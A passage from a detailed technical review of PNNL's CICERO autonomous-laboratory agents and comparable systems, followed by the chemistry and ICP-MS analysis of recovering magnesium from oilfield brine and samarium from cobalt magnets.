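CICERO's agents all used Gemini 2.5 Pro, which newer models have since overtaken. Ritchhart and colleagues expect CICERO to improve as language models do, but they haven't reported a rerun with a newer one. SciLink's documentation uses a preview of Gemini 3.1 Pro in its sample code, but only to instruct users, not to report new CICERO results. It's unclear whether a current model would still make the oxalate mistake, but rerunning the published prompts would be an easy way to find out.

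PNNL now describes three levels of autonomy for SciLink. In co-pilot mode, a researcher reviews and approves the agents' actions. In autopilot mode, the system handles routine steps and refers important decisions to a person. In autonomous mode, the agents decide whether a result is acceptable, within workflows that people have defined. The documentation for version 0.0.20 calls the middle level "supervised" and lists co-pilot as the default, except when another program calls SciLink through its server, in which case the default is autonomous.

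In the newer design, three coordinating agents, for planning, data analysis and simulation, assign work to specialist agents. Separate agents review the results, challenge the assumptions behind them, and help decide whether to proceed, revise the work or call in a person. The software follows its scientific rules strictly at first and relaxes how it carries out a task only if repeated attempts fail.

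This kind of checking could well have caught some of the errors in CICERO's scripts. But if the checking and planning agents use the same language model, they may have the same gaps in knowledge. A checker without the correct solubility for sodium oxalate will approve the bad concentration. PNNL's page doesn't give the number of errors the reviewing agents catch.

### AutoLabs, a system with test scores

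Another PNNL team has published such figures for AutoLabs, a different system that turns a chemist's description of an experiment into instructions for Big Kahuna, a larger laboratory robot made by Unchained Labs. Without AutoLabs, a scientist and an engineer can spend weeks working out the steps together, according to PNNL's *Agentic AI Bot Helps Scientists Speak to Robots, Speed up Experiments* (2026).

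AutoLabs has a supervisor agent and five specialists, which clarify the request, calculate amounts, arrange the vials, plan steps such as heating and stirring, and write the final procedure. In *Inside AutoLabs* (Rock-Torcivia, 2026), lead developer Gihan Panapitiya said the team had started with a single agent but found that it lost track of its instructions in long conversations. Another agent checks the procedure, either against a list of common mistakes or for mistakes of any kind. Ordinary code with fixed rules, not a language model, then does most of the conversion from the procedure to the robot's file. In CICERO, the language model writes the robot's script itself, which is more flexible but leaves more room for errors like the missing trash bin.

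To test the system, Panapitiya, Saldanha and colleagues (2026), in *AutoLabs*, wrote correct procedures for five experiments. The easiest was a set of eight calibration samples, and the hardest involved timed reactions with transfers between plates. They compared 20 versions of the system, running each version ten times, with two measures:

- The F1 score combines the share of the agent's steps that were correct with the share of the correct steps that it included. A perfect score is 1.
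- The error in chemical amounts is the typical difference from the correct amount, divided by the range between the smallest and largest correct amounts. A perfect score is 0.

The best F1 score, averaged over the five experiments, was about 0.87, and the lowest average error in amounts was about 0.03. The choice of language model mattered most. Replacing GPT-4o with o3-mini, a model trained to reason through problems in steps, cut the error in amounts by 75% in single-agent versions and by 83% in multi-agent versions. F1 scores changed much less. GPT-4o usually chose the right steps but got the quantities wrong. For instance, it treated a 1% solution of ethylene carbonate as the pure chemical.

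Tools and documents didn't always help. One agent passed "ammonia" instead of "28% ammonia" to a calculation tool, which returned the wrong concentration. Like CICERO's oxalate error, this would produce valid instructions for the wrong liquid. Retrieving procedures from three similar past experiments raised the average F1 score by 0.044 in one version of AutoLabs and lowered it by 0.024 in another, perhaps because the retrieved text sometimes led the model to make mistakes. SciLink relies heavily on retrieval, but nobody has published a comparison of CICERO's plans with and without retrieval.

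The results for human help are the most relevant to CICERO. Three data scientists and software engineers who knew little chemistry answered the agent's questions but did not correct its mistakes. On the easy and moderately difficult experiments, AutoLabs did better with a standing instruction to use its best judgment than with their help. An engineer who knew the robot well improved most of the scores but still overlooked errors, including missing stirring commands and an unwanted delay that ruined the timing of an experiment. Only one such expert took part, so this is weak evidence, but it is a reason for caution about CICERO's list of corrections, which can only include mistakes that someone noticed.

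Clear instructions helped more reliably. The agents left out the final step of cooling the samples to 25 °C about half the time when the description of the experiment didn't mention it, but almost never when it did. CICERO's long, specific prompt probably prevented many errors in the same way.

PNNL's announcement makes AutoLabs sound more finished than the paper does. According to the release, AutoLabs translated the experiments successfully "in every instance" and performs nearly as well as a well-trained scientist. Panapitiya and colleagues report that the final version's files always loaded for the first four experiments but occasionally had problems with the fifth. All five procedures made with the expert ran in simulation, but the robot physically carried out only the two simplest. The preprint, *AutoLabs* (2025), claimed "near-expert procedural accuracy", while the journal version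 claims only that AutoLabs approached expert-written procedures on the benchmark.

### Following instructions and choosing the chemistry

AutoLabs' users supplied the chemistry. CICERO's agent also had to devise the chemistry itself, and experiments with a different machine suggest that this is the harder part. *Evaluating LLM-based AI agents integrated with materials synthesis tools* (Yanguas-Gil, 2026) reviews Argonne National Laboratory's tests of agents that operate a machine for atomic layer deposition, a way of growing very thin films by exposing a surface to one gas after another.

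The tests compared nine language models in the same simple agent. Some tasks named the gases to use, so the agent only had to translate a request into the right command. Others named only the film, such as alumina, and the agent had to work out which of the available gases would make it. On a scale from 0 to 1, the models averaged 0.96 when they were told the gases and 0.82 when they had to choose. Each model attempted the 30 tasks of the second kind five times, and scores ranged from 0.39 for GPT-3.5 to 0.96 for o3. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a smaller model from the same family as CICERO's, scored 0.84. Models did worse on processes that rarely appear in the literature and on those with counterintuitive chemistry. CICERO's task was easy by this standard because its chemistry is well documented.

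Agents can also give inconsistent results. In a separate test on a simulated deposition machine, an agent had to find the shortest gas exposures that still gave full growth. It nearly always reported success, and the growth was close to the maximum. But over ten runs from the same starting point, it used different search strategies and settled on noticeably different exposure times. Yanguas-Gil argues that any evaluation of such agents should include repeated runs.

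In *Large language models do not replace chemists in a closed-loop catalysis experiment*, Yeow, Xiao and colleagues at the University of Liverpool compared language models directly with people. They repeated two of the batches, the first and the 24th, 20 times each to see how much the models' answers varied. They also compared results with and without reference documents attached. The CICERO paper reports only one plan for each round and one choice of metal for each liquid.

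## How the samples are processed and measured

### One plate's path through the laboratory

After the robot mixes the 96 trials, the solids need washing, dissolving and measuring to determine which recipe worked. PNNL called the laboratory "semi-autonomous" in its press release. The table shows how people and machines divided the work, according to Ritchhart and colleagues.

| Step | What happens | Manual or automatic |
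|---|---|---|
| Set-up | New pipette tips, plates and liquids go onto the robot's deck, and someone calibrates their positions | Manual |
| Mixing | The Opentrons Flex robot fills the wells, following the Planning Agent's script | Automatic |
| Washing | A centrifuge packs the solid to the bottom of each well, the liquid comes off and a rinse goes in, several times over | Mixed: a person carries the plate between robot and centrifuge |
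| Dissolving | Each solid sits in 400 µL of 3 M nitric acid at 60 °C overnight | Mostly automatic, using generated code |
| Dilution | Weak (2%) nitric acid thins the samples | Not stated |
| Transfer | The plate goes to the ICP-MS instrument | Manual |
| Measurement | The instrument works through all the samples | Automatic, once a person starts it |
| Calculation | An existing script turns the data into purity and yield | Automatic |
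| Next round | The agents propose new experiments, and people advise on the purity to aim for | Mixed |

In these trials, a person carried the plate between machines, though Nakouzi told PNNL's press office that the team had "connected" a robot, a sample handling device and two analytical instruments. The script calculated the purity and yield, and the agents used those figures to plan a second round. The press release says instead that AI automatically evaluated the data. SciLink has an agent that can write such scripts, but a fixed script treats every plate the same way.

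Washing the grains needs more care than moving the plates. After the centrifuge spins the plate for ten minutes, some of the original liquid stays trapped between the grains, along with metals that the recipe was supposed to leave behind. If those metals weren't washed off, ICP-MS would count them as part of the product. Ritchhart and colleagues describe moving plates and clicking buttons as trivial tasks with no significant bearing on the science, which is fair for moving the plates.

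If a tenth of the liquid stays behind each time, the calcium left from the Oklahoma water would by itself make pure magnesium hydroxide look only about 70% pure with no rinsing, about 96% after one rinse and about 99.6% after two. These calculations are not in the paper. Careless rinsing can also wash away some of the solid and lower the yield. The team reports "multiple cycles" of washing but not how many, how much liquid each one used or whether the robot or a person poured it off. Another laboratory would need those details to reproduce the results.

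The overnight acid treatment is necessary because ICP-MS needs a liquid free of particles. The University of Texas at Austin's user guide, *ICP-MS*, warns that even tiny solids don't ionize the same way as dissolved material. The rare earth oxalates from the neodymium magnets are the most likely to stay solid, because they dissolve less readily in acid than hydroxides do. Any undissolved oxalates would make the yield look too low. The team doesn't mention checking that everything had dissolved.

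### How ICP-MS counts atoms

A pump feeds the diluted sample into a nebulizer, which turns it into a fine mist. The mist enters an argon plasma at 6,000 to 10,000 kelvin. Within about two thousandths of a second, the droplets dry out, their compounds break apart and most of the metal atoms lose one electron, becoming ions. Because nearly all the ions have the same charge, the instrument can sort them by mass. They pass between four parallel rods, where a rapidly changing electric field lets one mass through at a time and steers the others into the rods. A detector counts the ions that get through.

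To turn counts into concentrations, the operator also runs solutions of known strength and fits a line relating counts to concentration. The operator then multiplies the result by the dilution factor, which can be large. The neodymium leachate contained 23,800 ppm of neodymium, and the team diluted its samples to between 10 and 500 parts per billion. Reaching even 500 parts per billion requires diluting the leachate nearly 48,000 times.

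An error in the feedstock measurement would matter more than an error in a single well because it would shift every yield on the plate in the same direction. Repeating wells wouldn't reveal it. The team also measured this leachate on a different ICP-MS instrument from the one it used for the solids, so any difference in calibration between the instruments would affect the yields.

Some particles have the same mass as the metal of interest. For example, argon from the plasma can pair with oxygen, and the pair weighs the same as an ordinary iron atom. The team passed the ions from its solids through helium. Paired atoms are bulkier than single ones, so they hit more helium atoms, lose more energy and mostly fail to reach the detector. Without this step, a product from the neodymium magnets could appear to contain iron that wasn't there.

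Neodymium causes a similar problem for terbium, one of the agent's possible co-products. One form of neodymium, paired with oxygen, has the same mass as terbium. If about 0.5% of the ions of that form picked up an oxygen atom, their signal would be as strong as that of the 16 ppm of terbium reported in the leachate. This calculation also isn't in the paper. Ritchhart and colleagues don't describe a correction for this, so the terbium figure is less certain than the neodymium one.

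### What the counts leave out

The plasma breaks up every compound in the sample. *Importance of ICPMS for speciation analysis is changing* (Feldmann, Raab and Krupp, 2017) explains that no information about the original molecules survives. ICP-MS can therefore show that a solid contains samarium, but not whether it was samarium carbonate or samarium hydroxide. It also measures some non-metals poorly. For instance, only about 14% of sulfur atoms become ions in the plasma, which makes it hard to measure how much sulfate from the leaching acid ended up in a product.

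This is why Ritchhart and colleagues often write "likely" when they discuss what formed. The wells of the first samarium plate turned pink, light brown and bluish green, which they attribute to different forms of cobalt hydroxide and related compounds. The explanation is plausible, but the elemental analysis can't confirm it.

How much metal a buyer would get depends partly on which compound the metal is in. Samarium makes up about 75% of the weight of its hydroxide but only 63% of its carbonate, and either would count as 100 mol% pure. Water in the solid adds further weight. In a larger test with 20 milliliters of the Oklahoma water, the team collected about 0.11 grams of solid. All the magnesium in that much water would make only about 0.088 grams of magnesium hydroxide, so roughly a fifth of the solid was probably something else, most likely water (calculated here from the team's figures).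 The metal impurities the team reported are far too small to account for the difference.

X-ray diffraction could identify the crystals, and weighing a sample before and after heating would show how much water it held. The team reports neither test. Doing both for every well would be impractical because a well of Oklahoma water yields only about a milligram of solid. A larger batch of the best product would provide enough material.

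### How much identical wells differed

The agent planned 12 copies of each of eight magnesium recipes, which let the team test repeatability. The measured concentrations had a standard deviation of 4.0–7.6%, and two of the 96 samples were outliers. This variation includes the effects of the whole procedure, including pipetting, washing and measurement. The University of Texas at Austin puts the usual precision of ICP-MS on liquids at about 1–3%, so at the upper end of the team's range most of the variation must have come from earlier steps.

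That precision is good enough for a screening experiment, because an error of a few percent won't hide the difference between a recipe that recovers a quarter of the metal and one that recovers nearly all of it. But the error limits how finely the results can rank the good recipes. With a standard deviation of 7.6%, a well with a true yield of 90% could easily be measured at 83% or 97%.

Purity is less sensitive to measurement error. It compares metals within a single sample, so an error in diluting that sample affects them all equally and cancels out. In a solid that is 99% magnesium, a 10% error in the measured impurities changes the purity by only about 0.1 percentage points.

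The scatter was worse for trace elements and for metals that had only partly precipitated. Partial precipitation would be expected to increase scatter because when the robot adds too little sodium hydroxide to precipitate all the magnesium, a slightly larger drop produces more solid. Once nearly all the magnesium is solid, a little extra sodium hydroxide barely changes the amount recovered. Software looking for the smallest adequate dose has to work near the point where the results are noisiest.

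The two outliers may be a bigger concern for the magnet trials. Ritchhart and colleagues don't explain what caused them or how they defined an outlier. At the same rate, every plate would contain about two bad wells, and the magnet plates relied more on varied conditions than on repeats. The best of 96 results is also more likely than the others to have had favorable errors. Running the winning recipe again in half a dozen wells would be a simple check. All the repeats came from one plate of one feedstock, so the test doesn't show how much results vary between days, operators or liquids.

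### Measuring cobalt by its color

Dissolved cobalt is pink because it absorbs green light, which gives the team a quicker way to measure it. A plate reader shines light of different wavelengths through each well, and the more cobalt there is, the less light gets through. The team used wavelengths from 460 to 610 nanometers on dissolved solids from the samarium trial and compared the resulting concentrations with those from ICP-MS. Plotted against each other, the two sets of results fell close to a straight line with a slope of 0.97. A slope of 1 would mean that both rose by the same amount.

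The main advantage of a plate reader is speed. *Multi-elemental analysis of aqueous geochemical samples by quadrupole inductively coupled plasma-mass spectrometry* (Wolf and Adams, 2015) gives a typical time of two to three minutes per sample, which comes to three to five hours for a plate, not counting the calibration solutions. PNNL's plate reader spent 0.2 seconds on each wavelength. If it took a reading at every nanometer, a full plate would take about 50 minutes. A single well-chosen wavelength might be enough, which would cut the time to about a minute. A plate reader is also easier to place beside a robot than a mass spectrometer, so results could reach the agents sooner and samples would need less carrying.

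As tested, though, the shortcut still included the longest wait, because the team measured the solids after a night in acid. Measuring the cobalt left in the liquid right after mixing would avoid that wait, but it would need its own calibration because cobalt's color depends on what surrounds it, as the many colors on the first plate suggest. The acid puts all the cobalt into much the same form, so its color reliably indicates how much there is.

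A low cobalt reading also doesn't prove that a recipe worked, because a well in which nothing precipitated would have almost no cobalt in its solid either. Samarium is nearly colorless, so the color reading can't easily show how much of it the recipe recovered. A practical compromise would be to use color to rule out the wells with too much cobalt and send only the rest to ICP-MS.

The method won't help with the Oklahoma water, because dissolved magnesium and calcium are colorless. It might work for neodymium and praseodymium, which absorb visible light weakly but at distinct wavelengths. Ritchhart and colleagues recommend optical measurement wherever a metal has a suitable signal, but they report a comparison only for cobalt.

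### Robotic arms and a larger laboratory

PNNL wants a robot to carry the plate, which a person does now. In the journal version of the paper, Ritchhart and colleagues say they are developing robotic arms connected to a full digital twin, a computer model of the laboratory in which researchers can rehearse an experiment before running it. PNNL can already test such equipment in its Autonomy Studio, where digital twins run next to the physical machines and motion-capture cameras help researchers compare the two. In March 2026, Nakouzi told PNNL that a robot in the studio was moving samples to a microscope. To work with CICERO, the robot would have to load a centrifuge and an ICP-MS instrument instead.

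Much of the hardware exists. *PRISM* describes a system in which language-model agents write the procedure and a digital twin checks it. An older Opentrons robot, a robotic arm and machines that seal and unseal plates can then carry it out without human help between steps. The equipment doesn't include a centrifuge, however, and repeated washing is the most laborious part of CICERO's procedure.

A person carrying a plate may also notice a spill or a solid that has come loose, so an automated system would need some way to detect such problems. The Department of Energy's *DOE Announces Four National Laboratory-Led Selections to Advance Robotics and Automation* (2026) describes a Brookhaven National Laboratory project that will address this by testing both whether a robot completed its movements and whether its work meets the needs of the experiment. PNNL leads none of the four projects, but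 the department intends other laboratories to reuse the projects' software and methods.

In August, PNNL (2026) said in *Inside PNNL's Lab-Wide Push for Trustworthy Autonomous Science* that it was also committing more than $5 million a year to automation across the laboratory, through the same internal program that paid to set up CICERO's instruments. A new software platform, ARCADIA, uses SciLink and lets researchers control robots in ordinary English. The plans include checkpoints where scientists confirm an agent's actions or conclusions before work continues.

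According to PNNL, the Opentrons Flex in the Critical Materials Separations Laboratory, which now runs on CICERO, has a magnetic plate and two modules that heat and shake samples. It can handle up to 2,000 µL per experiment, five times the volume in the second-round magnet trials. The laboratory's electrochemical, magnetic and biomolecular methods could require different sample handling. For example, a metal that collects on an electrode doesn't settle at the bottom of a well, so the centrifuge and the washing routine might not be useful. PNNL hasn't reported any CICERO results with these methods.

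## Magnesium from oilfield wastewater: one round of experiments

The team needed only one plate of experiments and one chemical, sodium hydroxide, for the Oklahoma water. At the best dose, 86% of the dissolved magnesium ended up in a solid whose metal atoms were 99.4% magnesium, although the water held more than four calcium atoms for every magnesium atom. A chemist can predict most of the outcome of this old reaction by hand, but not how much sodium hydroxide to add, so the team needed experiments to find the dose.

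### Why sodium hydroxide takes the magnesium first

In water, sodium hydroxide separates into sodium ions and hydroxide ions. Two hydroxide ions combine with one magnesium ion to form solid magnesium hydroxide. Calcium reacts in the same way, but its hydroxide dissolves much more readily. The solubility product, or Ksp, puts a number on the difference. For either metal, once the solid and the liquid are in balance,

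Ksp = metal concentration × (hydroxide concentration)²

with both concentrations in moles per liter. The square reflects the two hydroxides that go with each metal atom. If the right-hand side is smaller than Ksp, everything stays dissolved. If it is larger, solid forms until the two sides match again. Rearranging the formula gives the point at which each metal starts to precipitate:

hydroxide concentration = √(Ksp ÷ metal concentration)

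The table applies this to the Oklahoma water, using standard Ksp values for 25 °C. A hydroxide concentration of 1 mole per liter corresponds to a pH of 14, and each tenfold drop in hydroxide lowers the pH by one. This calculation and the estimates that follow are not in the paper.

| | Magnesium | Calcium |
|---|---|---|
| Concentration in the water | 1,840 ppm, or 0.076 moles per liter | 13,000 ppm, or 0.32 moles per liter |
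| Ksp of the hydroxide | 5.6 × 10⁻¹² | 5.0 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Hydroxide needed to start precipitation | 0.0000086 moles per liter | 0.0039 moles per liter |
| pH at that point | 8.9 | 11.6 |

Calcium needs about 450 times as much hydroxide as magnesium to start precipitating, even though the water contains much more calcium. Above pH 8.9, each additional pH unit cuts the dissolved magnesium to a hundredth, so about 99% of it should be solid by pH 9.9 and practically all of it by pH 11.6, with the calcium still dissolved. Strontium and barium should also stay dissolved, because their hydroxides are even more soluble than calcium's.

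The same reasoning gives a dose, which chemists measure in equivalents, here meaning units of sodium hydroxide per magnesium atom. Two equivalents should precipitate all the magnesium, and any more should begin to precipitate calcium. At 3.4 equivalents, the formula predicts a solid that is only about 60% magnesium, but the solid from the wells that received that dose was 99.4% magnesium.

### Why brine doesn't follow the formula

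The formula works well for dilute solutions, but the Oklahoma water contains more than 20 grams of dissolved metal per liter, plus the chloride and other ions that balance the metals' charge. At such high concentrations, ions of opposite charge gather around each other and behave as though they were less concentrated than they are. The usual measure of ion concentration for this purpose is ionic strength. *Investigation of the Role of Ionic Strength on Solubility Limits* (2025) examines its effect on solubility limits in brine from desalination plants in Kuwait. For the Oklahoma water, a rough correction would raise both pH thresholds by a few tenths and leave the gap between magnesium and calcium about the same.

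Some of the hydroxide also attaches to calcium ions that remain dissolved, or reacts with substances that aren't in the team's ICP-MS table, such as bicarbonate and ammonium, so it isn't available to precipitate magnesium. Hu (2019), in *Recovery of Ammonium and Magnesium from Produced Water by Struvite Precipitation*, measured about 600 milligrams of ammonium nitrogen per liter in oilfield water from the Permian Basin in New Mexico. Converting all of that ammonium to ammonia would use about three quarters as much hydroxide as precipitating all the magnesium in the same water. Ritchhart and colleagues give no ammonium figure for their Oklahoma sample, but a similar amount would help explain why two equivalents of hydroxide weren't enough.

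Carbonate causes the opposite problem by making calcium precipitate too early. Adding a base turns dissolved bicarbonate into carbonate, and calcium carbonate is far less soluble than calcium hydroxide. *Development of an electrolysis based system to continuously recover magnesium from seawater* describes a device that uses an electric current to make hydroxide in seawater. Calcium carbonate formed soon after the current was turned on, while calcium hydroxide formed only after the magnesium had run out. The method could produce a 99% pure magnesium compound if dissolved gases were removed first. *Recovery of reactive MgO from reject brine via the addition of NaOH* (2017) reports that adding sodium hydroxide to desalination brine also produced a little calcium carbonate along with the magnesium hydroxide.

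Mixing also matters because the pH briefly rises far above the average where a drop of sodium hydroxide lands, and calcium hydroxide can form there. Growing grains of magnesium hydroxide may then trap the calcium hydroxide before it dissolves again.

### What the plate showed

The 96 experiments tested only eight doses of sodium hydroxide, with 12 wells for each dose. Low doses gave a very pure solid but a poor yield, as expected when there is too little hydroxide to react with all the magnesium. The best result came at 3.4 equivalents. At higher doses calcium also precipitated, until the solid contained more calcium than magnesium.

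The table compares the solids with the water, counting only the alkaline earth metals, the chemical family that includes magnesium and calcium.

| Metal | Share in the water | Share in the solid at 3.4 equivalents | Share in the solid at high doses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Magnesium | About 19% | 99.4% | 41.4% |
| Calcium | About 80% | 0.6% or less | 56.5% |
| Strontium | About 1.3% | 0.6% or less | 2.0% |
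| Barium | About 0.004% | 0.6% or less | 0.007% |

The separation factor for magnesium over calcium works out to at least 700 at the best dose and about 3 at the high doses. Ritchhart and colleagues describe the high-dose solid as reflecting the mix of metals in the water, but magnesium's share is still more than twice as high in the solid as in the water. Precipitating all the calcium would have taken more than ten equivalents.

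Strontium makes up a larger share of the high-dose solid than of the water, which is odd because its hydroxide is more soluble than calcium's. A likely reason is that strontium precipitated as carbonate, which barely dissolves and can form when alkaline liquids absorb carbon dioxide from the air, but ICP-MS can't confirm this.

The 86% yield is harder to explain than the purity. When the team later treated a larger sample with about three equivalents, the pH rose to 12, and almost no magnesium should stay dissolved at that pH. Nobody measured the pH in the wells, but if it was similar, dissolved magnesium doesn't account for the missing 14%. The rinse water may have carried away fine grains, or the ICP-MS reading for the raw water may have been too high. Random error is a less likely explanation if the 86% is an average of 12 identical wells, but the paper doesn't specify whether it is.

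Measuring the magnesium in the discarded liquid, including any floating grains, would narrow this down. If washing carried the grains away, a gentler wash would raise the yield, but changing the dose, the only thing the agent planned to vary, would not.

Ritchhart and colleagues stopped after one round and call the recovery "near-optimal". That description fits the purity but overstates the yield, since a seventh of the magnesium is unaccounted for. A second plate with finer steps around 3.4 equivalents, or with different mixing times, could have shown whether more magnesium was recoverable. The task also demanded little of the robot, because a chemist could test eight doses of one chemical by hand.

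### The best dose is outside the reported plan

The agent's reported plan called for 1.5 to 2 equivalents. A plate filled that way could not have included the best dose, 3.4 equivalents, or produced the calcium-rich solids. If all the magnesium precipitated, those solids required at least 4.7 equivalents, two for the magnesium and the rest for the calcium that precipitated with it.

A confusion of units might explain part of this. If the agent counted in multiples of the theoretical requirement, then 1.5 to 2 would mean 3 to 4 equivalents, which includes 3.4 but not 4.7. Someone may also have widened the range before the run. The team did change the maximum reagent concentrations in the agents' plans, though the only example it names is the sodium oxalate for the neodymium magnets. The robot scripts, listed among the article's supporting files, should show what went into each well.

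The difference affects how much credit the agent deserves. A plan based on the solubility products would have stopped at two equivalents and missed the best recipe, making a second round necessary. If the agent chose the wider range, it followed the prompt's instruction to include conditions that might fail, and the instruction helped. If a person extended the range, the one-round success was due in good part to that person's judgment.

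### The 20-milliliter test

The team tested the recipe outside a plastic well by adding 9 milliliters of 0.5 M sodium hydroxide to 20 milliliters of the produced water. The pH rose to 12.07, and they collected about 0.11 grams of solid. Magnesium made up 98.68% of the solid's metal atoms, calcium 0.69% and sodium 0.62%.

The dose was 4.5 millimoles (thousandths of a mole) of sodium hydroxide for about 1.5 millimoles of magnesium, or roughly three equivalents, somewhat less than the best dose on the plate. The simple formula predicts a solid of about 70% purity at this dose. It also predicts that calcium starts to precipitate at pH 11.7 after dilution, yet hardly any precipitated at pH 12.07.

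Counting up the hydroxide shows why the formula was so far off:

- Precipitating all the magnesium would take about 3.0 millimoles.
- About 0.3 millimoles remained free in the liquid, judging by the pH.
- The calcium in the solid took up almost none.

The remaining 1.1 millimoles or so, a quarter of the dose, must have gone into other reactions. Ammonium at the level in Hu's Permian water would account for 0.85 millimoles. The Oklahoma water may contain much less, in which case bicarbonate or dissolved calcium took up more. The right dose therefore depends partly on substances that the team's metal analysis doesn't measure, which supports testing each liquid.

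The purity in the larger test looks slightly lower than the plate's 99.4%, but the two figures may not count the same metals. The team's composition for the high-dose solids lists only the four alkaline earths, which add up to 99.9%, so it leaves out nearly all of any sodium present. Excluding sodium, the solid from the larger test would be 99.3% magnesium, almost the same as on the plate. The sodium probably came from leftover salty liquid, and more rinsing would remove much of it.

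The solid was also too heavy to be pure magnesium hydroxide. It weighed 110 milligrams, and the sample could have produced at most 88 milligrams of the compound. The extra weight was most likely water. If the yield was 86%, as on the plate, only about 76 milligrams would be magnesium hydroxide, and nearly a third of the solid would be something else.

*Using Magnesium Hydroxide for Ocean Alkalinity Enhancement* (2025) compares industrial magnesium hydroxide with a paste precipitated from seawater. Both were more than 98% pure, but the degree of crystallinity was 0.83–0.85 for the industrial product and 0.16–0.33 for the paste. A poorly crystalline solid made of very fine grains can hold a lot of water.

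Ritchhart and colleagues report a yield similar to the plate's, but the description of the test in the preprint's supplementary information gives no number. The yield can't be calculated from the weight, because if the 0.11 grams were pure magnesium hydroxide, the yield would be about 125%. Dissolving a weighed portion and measuring its magnesium would give both the yield and the magnesium content by weight.

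The journal version also describes the volumes as a thousand times larger than those on the plate. The prompt limited each well to 360 microliters, and the larger mixture came to 29 milliliters, about 80 times that limit. If each well held 200 microliters of produced water, the same as the amount of leachate in the second samarium round, the volume of produced water alone increased by a factor of 100. Unless the team also ran a batch of a few hundred milliliters, the claim is about ten times too high.

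The test is still useful because it shows that the separation doesn't depend on the tiny scale of the wells. Ritchhart and colleagues acknowledge that they would need trials in continuously stirred tanks, at pilot scale and beyond, to confirm the result in the field. One reason is that strongly alkaline patches would take longer to mix in a large tank than in a few hundred microliters.

### Earlier recipes and the calcium step

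Ritchhart and colleagues write that their yield and purity are similar to those of other precipitation methods, and that their method doesn't require removing calcium first. They cite a 2020 paper by Hu and others on oilfield water. Hu's 2019 report, apparently from the same project, explains why calcium was a problem.

That project was meant to make struvite, a slow-release fertilizer that contains magnesium, ammonium and phosphate. When Hu added phosphate to the untreated wastewater, at most 6.1% of the ammonium came out of the water, because the calcium reacted with the phosphate. Hu therefore removed the calcium with sodium carbonate, which also removed some of the magnesium.

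| Carbonate added per calcium atom | Calcium removed | Magnesium lost |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 89.7% | 8.3% |
| 1.2 | 95.9% | 31.3% |
| 1.4 | 96.0% | 64.9% |

Hu chose the middle dose. Seawater has the same problem. *Lime/Sodium Carbonate Treated Seawater to Improve Flocculation and Sedimentation of Clay-Based Tailings* reports that sodium carbonate alone lowered the magnesium concentration from 1,420 to 920 milligrams per liter.

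After the calcium step, Hu recovered 96.8% of the magnesium in struvite that was about 92.8% pure by weight. That figure isn't directly comparable with PNNL's 86%, because it leaves out the magnesium lost to the carbonate and includes magnesium chloride that Hu added to match the ammonium. By a rough calculation, only about two thirds of the water's own magnesium reached the product, and about 70% of the magnesium in the final mixture came from the added chloride. PNNL's recipe is better at getting magnesium out of the water, but Hu's process also removes most of the ammonium, which is toxic to aquatic life.

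Hu needed the calcium step because of the phosphate, but sodium hydroxide doesn't require it. A US patent issued seven months before the preprint, *Extraction of alkaline earth metal hydroxides from produced oilfield brine* (2025), had already proposed adding sodium hydroxide to the brine in two stages. The operator filters off magnesium hydroxide after the first stage and calcium hydroxide after the second, then uses one or both to capture carbon dioxide as a solid. The first stage uses 0.1–1% sodium hydroxide by weight, and PNNL's best dose comes to about 1%. The patent's example is a computer model of the two reactions, so PNNL's plate adds measured results for the magnesium stage on a real sample.

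The earlier gel experiments by Butreddy and colleagues used artificial seawater, an easier starting point because seawater has about three times as much magnesium as calcium by weight. The Oklahoma water has far more calcium than magnesium, so reaching 99.4% purity from it is a better result than reaching the same purity from seawater would be.

A Russian patent, *Method for obtaining magnesium oxide from natural brines* (2022), describes a longer process. The operator first removes oil and iron from the oilfield water, then adds a lime slurry to precipitate magnesium hydroxide. Carbon dioxide turns the hydroxide into dissolved magnesium bicarbonate, which the operator separates from the remaining solids. Lime adds more calcium to the mixture, which may be why the process needs this extra purification.

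PNNL's team doesn't report removing iron from its sample. Iron hydroxide is much less soluble than magnesium hydroxide, so any dissolved iron would probably end up in the product. Hu found only 1.7 milligrams of iron per liter in the Permian water, which would hardly affect the purity, but water from another well could contain far more.

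## Samarium from cobalt magnets: a second round guided by Bayesian optimization

Samarium made up 21.9% of the metal atoms in the leachate from the samarium-cobalt magnets, and cobalt made up most of the rest. The first plate of experiments gave a solid that was 85.0% samarium. The team then used Bayesian optimization to choose conditions for a second plate, where about one well in seven reached a purity of 89% or better. PNNL didn't use the method in its other two trials, so this trial is the only test of that part of CICERO.

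### How bicarbonate separates samarium from cobalt

Sodium hydroxide alone would do this job badly. A calculation like the one for magnesium and calcium, with standard solubility values, has samarium hydroxide and cobalt hydroxide both starting to form between about pH 7 and 7.5. (This estimate and the others in this section are not in the paper, unless the text attributes them to the team.)

The pH of about 6.5 in the Planning Agent's proposal is slightly too acidic for either hydroxide, but sodium bicarbonate can still precipitate the samarium as carbonate:

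2 Sm³⁺ + 3 CO₃²⁻ → Sm₂(CO₃)₃

At pH 6.5, only a tiny fraction of the bicarbonate exists as carbonate. Samarium carbonate is so insoluble that this is enough to precipitate it, and more carbonate forms as precipitation uses it up. Cobalt carbonate is also poorly soluble, but more soluble than samarium carbonate. The recipe therefore needs enough bicarbonate to precipitate the samarium and not much more.

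The colors of the first plate are consistent with this. Ritchhart and colleagues report that pink solids appeared in wells with a lot of bicarbonate and little sodium hydroxide, and light brown solids in wells with the reverse. They attribute the colors to cobalt hydroxide, which can be pink, but cobalt carbonate is also pink and should form in wells with plenty of bicarbonate.

Some of the samarium may instead have precipitated as a sparingly soluble double salt with sodium and sulfate. The leachate contained a lot of sulfate from the acid, and both reagents add sodium. Ritchhart and colleagues suggest that such salts formed in the neodymium trial but don't mention them for samarium. ICP-MS would measure the samarium in either form. The difference would matter to a recycler who used hydrochloric acid instead, because any part of the yield that depended on sulfate would be lost.

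The chemistry was already known. The team cites a review of samarium-cobalt recycling as evidence that carbonate is selective for rare earths. It also cites a 2024 paper by Uysal and others on recovering samarium from waste magnets with ammonium bicarbonate. An agent with access to the literature should be able to find this approach. The team still had to determine how much of each reagent to add.

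### The first plate

Most combinations of doses worked poorly. Purity was about 40% or lower in about 82 of the 96 wells, so the 85.0% product was far purer than that of a typical well.

The paper gives this product a separation factor of 22.8, but its own percentages give a lower number:

(85.0 ÷ 15.0) ÷ (21.9 ÷ 78.1) = 5.67 ÷ 0.280 = 20.2

Rounding can't explain the gap. But the calculation counts every metal atom other than samarium as cobalt, and the solid may have contained other metals. For example, if 1.7% of its metal atoms were sodium left over from washing, the factor would be 22.8. The difference doesn't affect any conclusion.

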